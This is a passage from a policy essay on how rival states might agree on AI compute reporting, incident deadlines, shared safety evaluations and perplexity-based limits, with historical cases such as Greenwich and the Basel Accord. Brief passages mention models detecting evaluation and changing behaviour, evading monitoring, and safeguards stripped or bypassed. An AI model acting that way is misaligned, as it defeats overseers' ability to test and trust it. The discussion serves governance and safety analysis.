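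Companies can easily take part in the G7 framework, but their answers are hard to compare. One company might describe its testing in two paragraphs and another in ten pages, and readers still couldn't tell which had trained the larger model. The EU form is more useful for an agreement with a threshold because companies answer it with numbers.

Those numbers need an error margin. The European Commission's guidelines accept compute estimates that the developer believes are accurate to within 30%. If our developer reported only the first stage, 8.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the true figure could be between 5.7 × 10²⁵ and 1.05 × 10²⁶. An agreement would therefore have to specify whether the estimate or the top of the range counts against the threshold. Using the top of the range would cover more models, but it would also reward developers who measured carefully.

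The EU form protects confidential information by specifying who may see each field. Regulators can ask for details that companies building on the model never receive. Rival states could do the same. The public might learn only that a model had crossed 10²⁶, while the other government received the compute estimate and only the developer's own regulator saw the design. The leading state would still worry about leaks, so the two sides would probably argue more over who may see each field than over how many digits to report.

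Deadlines matter for a similar reason. Under the AI Act, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing 10²⁵ FLOP or learning that it will. Early notice gives regulators time to prepare, but in an agreement between rivals it would also reveal what each side was about to build.

### How quickly to report an incident

Deadlines for reporting incidents vary. California gives companies 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. New York gives them 72 hours. The EU's code of practice allows two to 15 days, depending on the harm. The GCSP article recommends about 72 hours as an international standard. That figure has a helpful precedent in the EU's data protection law, which has required companies to report data breaches within 72 hours since 2018.

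States that agreed on a 72-hour reporting deadline would still have to agree on when the clock starts. Suppose an engineer notices something odd at noon on a Wednesday, and the company confirms at noon the following Monday that a model was stolen. If the clock starts at the first suspicion, the report is due on Saturday. If it starts at confirmation, the report is due on Thursday, five days later. Companies would prefer the second rule, and could push the deadline back further by investigating slowly.

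States would also have to define what counts as an incident. Obernolte and Trahan's draft counts theft of a model's parameters, loss of control and any failure of a model's risk-mitigation measures. Read literally, the last category might include every time a user tricks a chatbot into giving a forbidden answer, which could make the serious cases hard to find. The GCSP article suggests more specific categories, such as autonomous cyberattacks that cause harm and failures of biological safeguards.

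### Why a format may be easier to agree on than a limit

Filling in a form is a much smaller burden than cancelling a training run, so the two sides have less to gain by holding out for their preferred format. Reporting demands are also easier to combine than rival safety tests. If state A wants to report compute and state B wants to report energy use, the form can have a line for each. Governments made a similar compromise in the Montreal Protocol, which limited both production and consumption.

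Governments already seem closer to agreement on procedures than on numerical thresholds. ICT4Peace's *New Report Finds Emerging AI Safety Convergence* (2026), which announced the Strategic Foresight Group's report, lists testing, security and incident reporting, but not the compute band, as areas where national rules are growing more alike.

But states may fight over a reporting format if they expect a limit to follow. Companies would want to have reported a high figure if a later treaty capped each country's compute at a percentage of what it had reported, but a low one if the treaty imposed duties above a threshold. Negotiators could reduce this problem by agreeing that early reports would not serve as a baseline, although the Washington ton and the 1990 emissions baseline suggest that such a promise might not last.

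### Objections to counting compute

A fixed threshold becomes outdated as developers learn to do more with less compute. MIRI cites a 2024 estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls about threefold each year, and adds that newer data suggest a much faster decline. Even at the slower rate, a capability that now needs 10²⁶ FLOP would need only 10²⁵ in just over two years, or in one year if the decline were tenfold annually.

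Governments could lower the threshold on a schedule. If they divided it by three each year, 10²⁶ would become 1.1 × 10²⁵ after two years. They wouldn't have to renegotiate the number, but the rules would cover smaller and smaller developers. At MIRI's price of a million dollars for 10²⁴ FLOP, a run at the new threshold would cost about $11 million instead of $100 million. MIRI proposes restricting research into better algorithms and letting monitored runs use only the old ones. This would keep the threshold useful for longer, but inspectors would then have to monitor research as well as chips, partly through interviews and whistleblowers.

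ITIF's *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025) objects that compute thresholds are blunt and that governments should regulate how systems perform. This is a serious criticism of a ban based on compute, since a large model may be harmless and a small one dangerous. It is a weaker criticism of a reporting rule, which can use compute to decide which models to examine first and rely on later tests to judge whether they are dangerous.

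Training compute also leaves out the compute used when people run a model. Many models give better answers if they spend longer reasoning. Producing a token takes about two operations per parameter, so our trillion-parameter model would use 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP to write a million tokens of reasoning. It could do this 40 million times before matching the compute of its first training stage. A developer could therefore make a model much more capable on hard problems without coming near a training threshold.

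A reporting format can partly address this by including how much run-time compute the developer allowed when testing the model. A government would then know whether a reassuring result came from a model that ran for ten seconds or ten hours. A ban on training can't be fixed this way and would need separate limits on how people use the chips.

Finally, companies and governments may lie. No statement in Schuett and colleagues' survey of experts got stronger agreement than the one that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds (1.56). Compute at least leaves physical traces. Suppose inspectors know that a data centre has 50,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations per second, and that training typically uses 40% of this capacity. Together the chips do 2 × 10¹⁹ useful operations per second, so a reported run of 8.1 × 10²⁵ operations should take about 47 days. If the chips spent 90 days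 training the model, the developer probably used nearly twice the compute it reported.

This check works only for data centres that inspectors know about. Scher and colleagues would look for hidden ones by tracking chip sales, electricity use and tips from whistleblowers. Small clusters would be the hardest to find. MIRI's agreement would monitor any cluster of 16 or more Nvidia H100 chips, but MIRI admits that it probably could not do so reliably. Sixteen H100s would take two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, but a few hundred could get there in weeks. Missing some clusters of a few hundred chips would be tolerable under an agreement that only required reports above 10²⁶ FLOP, but not under a ban at 10²⁴.

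## Shared evaluation methods as focal points

Compute can help governments decide which models to examine first, but they need evaluations to find out what those models can do. If a treaty required every frontier model to pass "an evaluation", negotiators would still have to settle at least which threat to test for, which tasks to use, how hard testers should try to draw out the model's abilities, how to score the results and what counts as a pass.

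### What goes into an evaluation

In a test of whether a model helps people make biological weapons, the threat could be a novice with no training or a skilled biologist who lacks one piece of knowledge. A model may be much more useful to one than to the other.

The tasks have to simulate the real activity. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, gives the example of having novices work through a simulation of the core steps, some with a model and some without. The testers then measure how much the model raises the success rate. Exam questions cost less, but they test a model's knowledge without showing whether a novice could use it.

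Elicitation means drawing out a model's abilities during testing. Testers can use the version that customers get, which refuses dangerous requests, or have the developer switch the refusals off. They can also give the model search tools and more time to reason. Someone then has to grade the results, decide whether partial success counts, and compare the score with a pass mark.

Suppose institutes in states A and B test the same model, made by a company in A. They agree to have novices attempt a harmless laboratory exercise, and to fail any model that raises the novices' success rate by more than 10 percentage points.

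| | A's institute | B's institute |
|---|---|---|
| Version tested | As customers get it | Refusals switched off |
| Training for the novices | None | Two days on how to use the model |
| Successes without the model | 20 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| Successes with the model | 26 of 100 | 45 of 100 |
| Rise | 6 points | 25 points |
| Verdict | Pass | Fail |

Both institutes did honest, competent work, but A's institute measured what an ordinary customer could do, and B's measured what a determined thief could do with a stolen copy.

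Even A's result would fail if the limit were a 25% relative increase, because going from 20 successes to 26 is a rise of only 6 percentage points but a relative increase of 30%. With 100 people in each group, the true effect could plausibly be anything from a slight fall to a rise of almost 18 points. To rule out a 10-point rise with 95% confidence, A's institute would need about 850 people in each group, assuming the success rates stayed the same.

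If B's verdict stands, the company loses months of sales while it strengthens its safeguards, and State A loses part of its lead. The company avoids that loss if A's verdict stands, but people in both countries bear the risk that someone steals the model or bypasses its safeguards to get an answer.

The choice of version also affects the two countries' companies differently. State B's companies publish most of their models, and anyone who downloads a model can strip out its refusals, so it makes sense to test those models with the refusals off. State A's companies would face an easier test if their models were tested as customers get them. State B would therefore want testers to switch off the refusals in both countries' models.

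### What happened when governments tested together

The international network of AI safety institutes has published three joint testing exercises. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examines who did what in each.

| | November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What they tested | One model on three benchmarks | Harmful answers in ten languages, and cyber abilities | AI agents: data leaks, fraud and cyber abilities |
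| Who led | United States, Britain, Singapore | Singapore and Japan (languages), Britain (cyber) | Singapore (leaks and fraud), Britain (cyber) |
| Who else ran models | Nobody named | Australia | Australia, France, South Korea, EU AI Office |

In the 2024 pilot, the three leaders tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. The American institute ran a test in 14 languages and found that the model did much better in English than in Yoruba or Swahili.

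The second exercise showed how much results depend on scoring. Singapore put more than 6,000 translated prompts to two models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B. Another AI model scored the answers and people checked them. The AI scorer and the human checkers disagreed more than 5% of the time in six of the ten languages, most often in Japanese (18.9%) and Telugu (15.0%). In Kiswahili, the tested models sometimes gave part of a set of harmful instructions along with a disclaimer. Two careful graders could easily disagree about whether such an answer counts as a refusal.

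Scoring agents was harder still. In the third exercise, automated scorers and human reviewers disagreed between 15% and 41% of the time, depending on which AI model did the scoring. The parties would have to agree on which scores to trust before applying any pass mark. South Korea's institute also tried different model sizes and levels of randomness in the answers, while France's gave the automated judge different instructions. A treaty would have to fix these settings or limit how much they could vary.

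Adan and colleagues also coded each institute's role in each exercise, which gave 29 records, ten for each of the first two exercises and nine for the third, which the United States did not join. The institutes that led an exercise also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. Singapore and Britain did so all three times. There is no record of Canada or Kenya running a model in any exercise.

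Kenya's case matters most for a treaty between rivals. For the third exercise, its institute wrote ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, but Singapore ran them on its own platform and the scoring followed Singapore's methods. The automated scorers were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, so the people best placed to notice the mistakes had little control over the scoring. The published reports may understate what the smaller participants did, and they do not show whether Kenya wanted a larger role. Still, neither the United States nor China would be likely to accept Kenya's role in a test that could delay its own companies, because a state that writes tasks but cannot run them has to trust whoever does.

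The exercises are weak evidence that a shared method could settle a dispute between rivals. China is not one of the network's ten members. In the first two exercises, the institutes used models that anyone could already download, so no company had a release at stake. In late 2025 the network renamed itself the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a name that no longer mentions safety. Adan and colleagues, who reviewed everything the network had published by October 2026, found no later joint exercise.

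### Could one number replace the tests?

Negotiators could avoid many of these choices if a single number tracked how powerful a model was. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed such a number in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026). He argued that AI companies should compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. The companies would agree on common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and stop at each limit until they had better ways to understand and monitor AI behaviour.

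A week later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, called for evolving limits on how far AI may surpass people (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). Companies would have to prove that their safeguards worked before crossing each limit.

To calculate perplexity, testers have a model predict each token in a text from the tokens before it. If the model assigns the correct token a probability *p*, its loss on that token is −ln *p*. The average loss over the whole text is the log-perplexity, and lower is better. A model that always assigned the correct token a probability of 40% would score 0.92, compared with 0.69 at 50%.

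According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), OpenAI put GPT-3.5 at about 0.99, GPT-4 at about 0.91, and its newest models below 0.8. A model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70.

Perplexity has some of the qualities a focal point needs. It is a single number and can be measured without writing secret questions about weapons. Lorica (2026) observes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that it has also stayed useful while many benchmarks have become obsolete. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that Ajeya Cotra of METR called it a natural metric to build limits around.

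But a measure can stand out even when no particular value on it does. Limits of 0.70 and 0.75 are both round numbers, so neither stands out from the other. The best score that any company has reached might be more conspicuous, but the companies cannot yet tell which of them has it, because their scores are not comparable.

A limit on average loss per token can treat equally good models differently because companies split text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 130. If one splits the passage into 130 tokens, its average loss is 1.0 per token. If the other splits it into 200, its average is 0.65, and it appears to have crossed a limit of 0.70. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so its models would look closer to any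 such limit.

Each of the two companies also measures loss on its own data, so only the shapes of their published curves can be compared (Faisal, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, 2026). These problems look fixable. Testers could average the loss over characters instead of tokens, and Larsen, Lifland and Westover think a third party could fairly easily make a shared dataset (*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, 2026).

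### Anthropic's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's figures, but argued that perplexity has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

The most serious problem with perplexity is that it measures only pretraining, when a model learns to predict text. It misses reinforcement learning, the later stage when a model is rewarded for doing tasks well. *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (凤凰网科技, 2026), a Chinese news report, gives Kaplan's examples. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but scored 127 and 142.5 on an overall measure of capability. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than o3 but scored only 137, against 149 for o3. A limit on perplexity could therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 while allowing the more capable o3.

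OpenAI's own figures support this objection. Mowshowitz notes that they show little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. A limit just below GPT-4's score would have done little to hold back the progress made in that time.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, tried to measure this gap. Among reasoning models that anyone can download, capability at a fixed perplexity rose about 52% as fast as it did at the frontier of such models (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the same held for the leading closed models, a cap on perplexity would at best roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov doubts it would hold exactly, because companies under a cap would put more effort into other ways of improving their models.

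Kaplan also thinks that companies could get around a limit with very little effort, by changing their training so that a model's loss looks worse while its abilities stay the same. Larsen and colleagues give an extreme example. A model that never writes the letter "z" could still be extremely capable, but it gives zero probability to any token containing one. Since −ln 0 is infinite, its perplexity on ordinary English would be infinite too. Anyone would spot this trick, but subtler ones might pass. Larsen and colleagues would have auditors read the training code and data and try to recover hidden abilities, but that would bring back the dispute over disclosure that using a single number seemed to avoid.

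A limit on pretraining would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. Anthropic has evidence that flawed training environments contributed to some recent incidents.

Kaplan would also track what models can do after all their training, how well they can evade monitoring, and how much they speed up AI research. The overall capability of finished models is the easiest of these to turn into one number. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes a statistical method for placing the results of many tests on a single scale. Negotiators would still have to choose the tests, and if a high score brought restrictions, each side would want to leave out the tests on which its own models did best.

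Larsen and colleagues still favour a perplexity limit, because companies could adopt it now and amend it later. This is a reasonable argument for a first agreement among American companies, but a weaker one for an agreement between the United States and China, because a common limit works like the capability ceiling that leaders dislike. Pachocki also acknowledged that publishing the figures shows competitors where OpenAI stands. Perplexity therefore seems more promising as one item in a reporting format than as the limit itself.

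### Secrecy, ageing and missing evidence

A focal point works only if everyone can see it, but testers have good reasons to keep tests for dangerous biological or cyber capabilities secret. The questions could help an attacker, and a company that knew them could train its model to score well or badly. If State A wrote a secret test, State B would suspect that A had shown it to A's own companies. Publishing the test would remove that suspicion but make the results unreliable.

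Tests also go out of date quickly, because a test no longer distinguishes between the leading models once they all get nearly every question right. The results for a particular model can go out of date even sooner. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, warn that an accurate finding may become misleading within days or weeks, because developers keep changing their models and the software around them. If a treaty takes a year or two to come into effect, as MIRI expected, a test named in its text might be useless by the time anyone has to pass it.

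The hardest problem is that a test can show that a model has a dangerous ability but cannot prove that it lacks one. Suppose a model succeeds at a cyberattack once in every thousand attempts on average, and that the attempts are independent. An institute that tries 100 times has a 90% chance of seeing no successes, while a criminal who tries 1,000 times has a 63% chance of at least one. More attempts would help, but the institute may still miss a more effective way to prompt the model that someone discovers after its release.

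Models can make this worse by detecting when they are being evaluated and adjusting their behaviour. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, notes that recent models do this, and that full access to a model's parameters and training logs does not solve the problem. Two rival institutes could therefore share everything they had and both still misjudge a model.

Uncertainty about where the danger begins may also weaken cooperation directly. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) draws on laboratory games in which players had to pool enough money to avert a climate catastrophe. When they did not know how much was enough, contributions collapsed, even though the players understood the stakes and preferred to cooperate. If two states agreed on a pass mark, each would know what the other had promised, but not whether the promise was enough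 to keep them safe.

### Agreeing on the procedure

States might do better to agree on a testing process than on specific test questions. Brundage and colleagues recommend a standard process for audits within which auditors choose their own methods. Their recommendation is for private auditors and companies, but two governments could do the same. For example, each government's institute might be allowed 20 testers and 30 days with every new frontier model, with refusals disabled, and use its own secret tasks.

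Equal time and equal access for testers are a more obvious focal point than any particular exam. A procedure based on them would also go out of date more slowly, because testers could bring new tasks each time. Brundage and colleagues suggest attaching conditions to each finding so that it lapses automatically when the model changes too much. To protect secrets, they would show some material only to a few members of the auditing team, on the company's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement.

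The two institutes could still reach opposite verdicts, as they did in the example. If one failure were enough to block a model, each state could veto its rival's products, and if one pass were enough to approve it, each state could approve its own. One solution is to require an institute that finds a dangerous ability to make the model repeat it in front of both sides, using a harmless stand-in where possible. If neither institute managed this in 30 days, the model would pass.

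Such a pass would mean that both sides had looked as hard as they had promised to, not that the model was safe. The 30 days would be as arbitrary as any compute threshold, but the states would no longer have to agree on a scientific question that neither can answer.

States could also agree in advance on what happens when a model fails an evaluation. Mengesha proposes a registry in which companies and governments file plans listing the events that would make them act and what they would do. A state that had promised to delay any model that failed would find it harder to argue for an exception when its own model failed.

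The same procedure would not burden the leading and following states equally. The leader's models would probably be the first to show dangerous abilities, and the follower's testers would learn more from them than the leader's testers would learn from the follower's models. The leader might therefore accept the procedure only if testers had narrower access, and the two states would then bargain over how much testers may see.

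The two states could find out how serious these differences are before any release depended on them. Their institutes could start as the network did, with models anyone can download, and run the same procedure separately. If they reached different verdicts, they could change one setting at a time until they found the cause, then negotiate over that setting instead of the whole test.

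## When powerful states set the standard

A powerful government can write a whole test itself and leave other governments to decide whether to follow it, so it may not have to negotiate each detail.

Stephen Krasner argued in 1991 that power had decided most disputes over international communications. Governments usually agreed that some rule was better than none, because two radio stations on the same frequency drown each other out. They disagreed about which rule to adopt, because several possible agreements lay on the Pareto frontier, where no government could gain without another losing. The stronger side tended to get the rule it wanted.

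Power in this sense did not always belong to the richest countries. Many developing countries wanted the right to refuse to let foreign satellites photograph their territory. The United States never accepted a duty to ask permission, because it could take the pictures without their help. But it needed their cooperation on radio frequencies, because any country with a transmitter can interfere with its neighbours. Rich countries had favoured first come, first served, but developing countries gradually won a reserved share of frequencies and satellite positions.

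AI has some of both problems. The United States can test its own companies' models without anyone's permission. But it can't keep dangerous models out of circulation by itself, because a capable developer in any other country could release one.

### How a strong state gets its way

A state with a large market can spread its rules without a treaty. Suppose a developer in state A makes $500 million a year from customers in state B, before the cost of meeting B's new safety rule. Following the rule everywhere would cost $300 million a year, and keeping a separate version for B would cost $350 million. The developer earns the most by following B's rule everywhere. It may then ask A's government to impose the rule on its domestic rivals, which have avoided the expense. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls the European version of this the Brussels effect.

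The effect disappears if both options cost more than $500 million, because the developer would do better to leave B's market. It is also weak when separate versions are cheap to make. A developer is unlikely to train a frontier model twice, so a rule about training may spread, but the developer can easily switch on a content filter for just one country's users.

A state can also move first. If A has already passed a law, trained inspectors and made its companies build around its test, B can no longer expect A to switch, so B does better to adopt A's test than to insist on its own. If A had only announced its test, B could hold out in the hope that A would withdraw it. If B has made the same investment in its own test, both may be unwilling to switch.

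A third method is to go ahead without the others, which the political scientist Lloyd Gruber calls "go-it-alone power". Suppose B is content with having no rule, which is worth 2 to it. A and its ally C adopt a rule and close their markets to anyone who refuses it. Staying out is now worth 0 to B and joining is worth 1, so B joins, although it was better off with no rule. B agrees only because A and C made staying out worse, whereas in a usual bargaining problem every party prefers a deal to having none.

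Finally, a state may control something that others need. Suppose A's chips are worth 10 to B, B's own chips are worth 5, and A will sell only if B accepts inspections that cost B 3. B accepts, because A's chips are still worth 7 after the inspections. Once B's own chips are worth 8, B will refuse. A's threat to withhold its chips gives B a reason to improve its own, so A's leverage tends to decline.

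These methods work best when no equally strong state objects. Daniel Drezner, another political scientist, argued in 2007 that the outcome of global regulation depends mainly on whether the largest economies agree, because smaller economies can rarely do without access to the largest ones' markets. He distinguishes four cases.

| | Other states go along | Other states object |
|---|---|---|
| **The largest economies agree** | One standard spreads everywhere | The large economies write it in a small club and press the rest to adopt it |
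| **The largest economies disagree** | Rival standards compete for followers | States sign rules that nobody enforces |

Drezner was writing mainly about the United States and the European Union, which have backed rival rules on genetically modified food for decades. China is clearly a large power in frontier AI, so the top row would require the United States and China to agree.

### Greenwich, 1884

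In the nineteenth century, mapmakers measured longitude from Greenwich, Paris, Cadiz and several other places. A captain who bought charts from two countries had to convert longitudes from one to the other. In October 1884, delegates from 25 countries met in Washington to choose a common prime meridian.

The delegates agreed unanimously that there should be a single prime meridian, then argued over where it should run. The French delegates, led by the astronomer Jules Janssen and the diplomat Albert Lefaivre, proposed a neutral meridian that would cross no great continent, perhaps through the Azores or the Bering Strait. They objected that if Greenwich were chosen, France would have to redraw its charts while Britain changed nothing. Lefaivre said that Greenwich's only merit was the size of the interests gathered around it.

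Those interests were large. Sandford Fleming, a Canadian railway engineer in the British delegation, showed that 72% of the world's shipping tonnage already used Greenwich and 8% used Paris. Choosing Greenwich would therefore require ships carrying 28% of the tonnage to change their charts, compared with 92% for Paris and 100% for a neutral line. A neutral line would also have needed an observatory to fix its position, and someone would have owned that observatory.

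The French proposal lost by 21 votes to 3, with only Brazil and San Domingo joining France. The conference then chose Greenwich by 22 votes to 1. San Domingo voted against, and France and Brazil abstained.

In return, Britain joined the Metre Convention, the treaty behind the metric system, shortly before the Washington meeting. A scientific conference in Rome had recommended Greenwich the year before and expressed hope that Britain would move towards the metric system. The Washington delegates also backed a French request for more study of decimal units for angles and time, but neither gesture won France's vote for Greenwich.

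France did not have to comply, because the conference could only make recommendations. In 1891 France put the whole country on Paris time. In 1911 it moved its clocks to match Greenwich, but the law described the new time as Paris mean time slowed by 9 minutes and 21 seconds, without mentioning Greenwich. France also became home to the international bureau that coordinated the world's time signals, so it gained some influence over the system it had opposed.

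It is hard to say how much British power influenced the choice of Greenwich. Britain did not threaten anyone at the conference, and a delegate who cared only about saving work would have voted for Greenwich because so many ships already used British charts. But they used those charts because Britain had the largest merchant fleet and a navy that surveyed the world's coasts, so British power had made Greenwich the obvious choice before the delegates arrived.

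Greenwich also needed no enforcement. A country that kept its own meridian mostly inconvenienced its own sailors and mapmakers, but a country that skips an AI safety test saves time and may pull ahead. The case is therefore better evidence of how states choose a standard than of how they stick to one.

### Bank capital, 1988

The Basel Accord imposed costs that states wanted to avoid. Banks hold capital, mostly shareholders' money, to absorb losses when borrowers don't repay. More capital makes a bank safer but usually makes its lending more expensive.

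After Mexico and other countries struggled to repay their debts in 1982, Congress wanted American banks to hold more capital. The banks complained that they would lose business to foreign competitors, especially Japanese banks, which held less. Regulators from the main financial centres were already meeting in Basel, but they could not agree on a definition of capital.

In January 1987 the American and British authorities announced they had agreed on a definition of their own. New York and London were the two most important centres of international banking, and foreign banks had reason to fear they would have to meet the new standard to operate or expand there. Japan reached an agreement with them later that year. The Basel Committee published a draft in December, and its twelve member countries approved the final accord in July 1988.

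The accord required international banks to hold capital worth at least 8% of their assets, weighted by risk, by the end of 1992. A bank might, for example, have $100 million each in government bonds, home mortgages and business loans.

| | Amount | Weight | Weighted amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonds of a wealthy country's government | $100m | 0% | $0m |
| Home mortgages | $100m | 50% | $50m |
| Business loans | $100m | 100% | $100m |
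| **Total** | $300m | | $150m |

The bank needs 8% of $150 million, or $12 million, in capital. Japan won a concession on what could count as capital. Its banks owned shares that had risen far above their purchase price, and the accord let them count 45% of those unrealised gains.

The political scientists Thomas Oatley and Robert Nabors describe the accord as redistribution. American politicians had to satisfy both voters who wanted stricter rules after the debt crisis and banks that did not want to bear the cost alone. An international standard let them satisfy both by passing some of the cost to foreign banks. On this account, Japan joined because the United States and Britain could shut its banks out, not because the accord made it better off.

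Other accounts stress a danger shared by all the regulators. Ethan Kapstein argued that after 1982 they worried that one large bank's failure could spread across borders. A country that raised its requirements alone would put its banks at a disadvantage, so each waited for the others. A common standard removed that disadvantage, and every country gained from a safer system.

The Anglo-American threat supports Oatley and Nabors's argument, since a country that expected to gain should have needed less pushing. But Japan might have wanted a common standard and held out for better terms, as states do in Fearon's model. The economist John Wagster later found that shareholders of Japanese banks gained about 32% from the accord, judging by share price movements on the days when news of it came out. If investors were right, the accord took little from Japan, whatever the Americans intended. The estimate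 is less reliable, however, because Japanese share prices were soaring at the time. The concession also looked much less valuable after the market crashed in 1990 and the unrealised gains shrank.

The evidence is better on how the accord came about than on who profited from it. Two governments broke a deadlock in about eighteen months by agreeing on a definition between themselves and putting those who ignored it at a disadvantage. Over 100 countries eventually adopted the standard, including many that were not represented in Basel. Banks learned to move risks into forms that carried low risk weights, and regulators had to rewrite the rules in 2004 and again after the 2008 financial crisis.

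### American, European and Chinese rules for AI

The United States relies largely on voluntary agreements with companies in its approach to frontier AI. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give a government institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, access to major new models before and after release. The institute can test a model and suggest fixes, but the agreements give it no power to stop a release.

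President Trump added a second arrangement on 29 September 2026, when he published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is his preferred name for AI in general. The six signatories were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). They promised internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Critics saw little in the accord that would constrain the companies. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

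Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) reported that the audits are to be internal and external, and that the White House was considering whether to turn the accord into binding regulation.

All six companies are American, but people in most countries use their products. If auditors settle on one method for checking a developer's controls, other governments may find it easier to copy that method than to write their own. The United States would then have set a standard by moving first, although the accord is so far more of an outline than a method others could copy.

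The European Union relies on access to its market to extend its standards abroad. Its AI Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is based. The European Commission can fine companies that break its rules up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Independent experts drafted the EU's voluntary code of practice in consultation with companies and others. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it when it came out in 2025, which is some evidence that American developers will accept a European text to keep European customers. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Both must still obey the AI Act, but they have to show in other ways that they do so for the parts of the code they did not sign.

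Developers can respond to EU rules by keeping products out of Europe. In 2024 Meta withheld a model that could handle images as well as text, and blamed unpredictable regulation. Losing access to such products hurts the EU more than it would if Europe had several frontier developers of its own. The EU's influence therefore depends on keeping the burden of its rules below what its market is worth to the companies.

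China combines a large market with detailed national standards. A 2025 standard from TC260 specifies how companies should test chatbots offered to the public. A company needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk. In a sample of 1,000, at least 900 answers must be acceptable. The chatbot must also refuse at least 95% of the questions it ought to refuse, and no more than 5% of those it ought to answer. The standard is formally a recommendation, but regulators use it when they decide whether a service may launch.

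A national standard often serves domestic purposes that other countries don't share. Other countries could borrow the sampling method and pass marks from TC260's test, but they are much less likely to borrow the questions, because the risks these cover include incitement to overthrow the state and other political content. TC260 also did not design the test to find out whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon.

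China's developers also publish many of their models, and Beijing has been courting other countries with them, as Roytburg (2026) notes in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*. Chinese models could become popular abroad even if Chinese rules do not. Users abroad can also strip out the safeguards that TC260 requires.

### Chips as leverage

The United States also controls a needed input, because American companies design the best AI chips and the government decides which of them China may buy. On 16 November 2026, three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department tightened the restrictions again. The new measures cover chips in overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

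American controls on chip exports are meant to slow China down, not to make it adopt a safety standard, so they are poor leverage for a standard. Withholding chips can change what China does only if complying would get it the chips, and nobody has offered it that bargain. The export rule of January 2025, since dropped, came closer to offering other countries such a bargain, because it gave some data-centre operators easier access to chips if they met American security requirements.

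The leverage may be shrinking too. Bessent said that the H200, Nvidia's second-tier chip, was still the best that China could buy under licence, and that Chinese companies had ordered few because they were building up their own supply. He thought these companies were probably many years behind. If so, China is giving up a lot to avoid depending on American chips, and might make a similar sacrifice to avoid an American test.

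### What the 2026 summits settled

By September 2026, neither the American nor the Chinese government could expect the other to simply adopt its rules. On 8 September, American agencies accused six Chinese companies of copying the abilities of American models by training on their outputs, and China denied it. Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, also report that Beijing objected to safety measures that could stop it from catching up.

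On 20 September, after meeting the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York, Bessent said that the United States had proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. Xi then made a state visit to Washington. On the first full day of the visit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that this was China's position too, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). Xi was more open to limits, saying that people should always keep AI development under their control, according to The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026).

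The visit ended on 25 September with two agreements on AI. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs lists them in *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) as a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange in November, and a bilateral channel for AI incidents. Both are in one item of the list, which also covers the lease of two giant pandas and tariffs.

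Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the governments did not say which incidents would justify using the channel or what each would have to tell the other. Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University, told Lim and Kok that named contacts and a shared way to classify incidents could help each side understand the other's intentions early in a crisis. Earlier hotlines have a poor record. In 1999, for example, American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade.

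The two sides did not settle on a name for the technology. The White House announced that both had agreed to call it "super intelligence", but the Chinese list refers to AI throughout. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) describes an executive order, signed by Trump on 29 September, that replaces the term "artificial intelligence". A word is easy to change, so this difference is a small but telling sign of the limits on one government's ability to set terms for the other.

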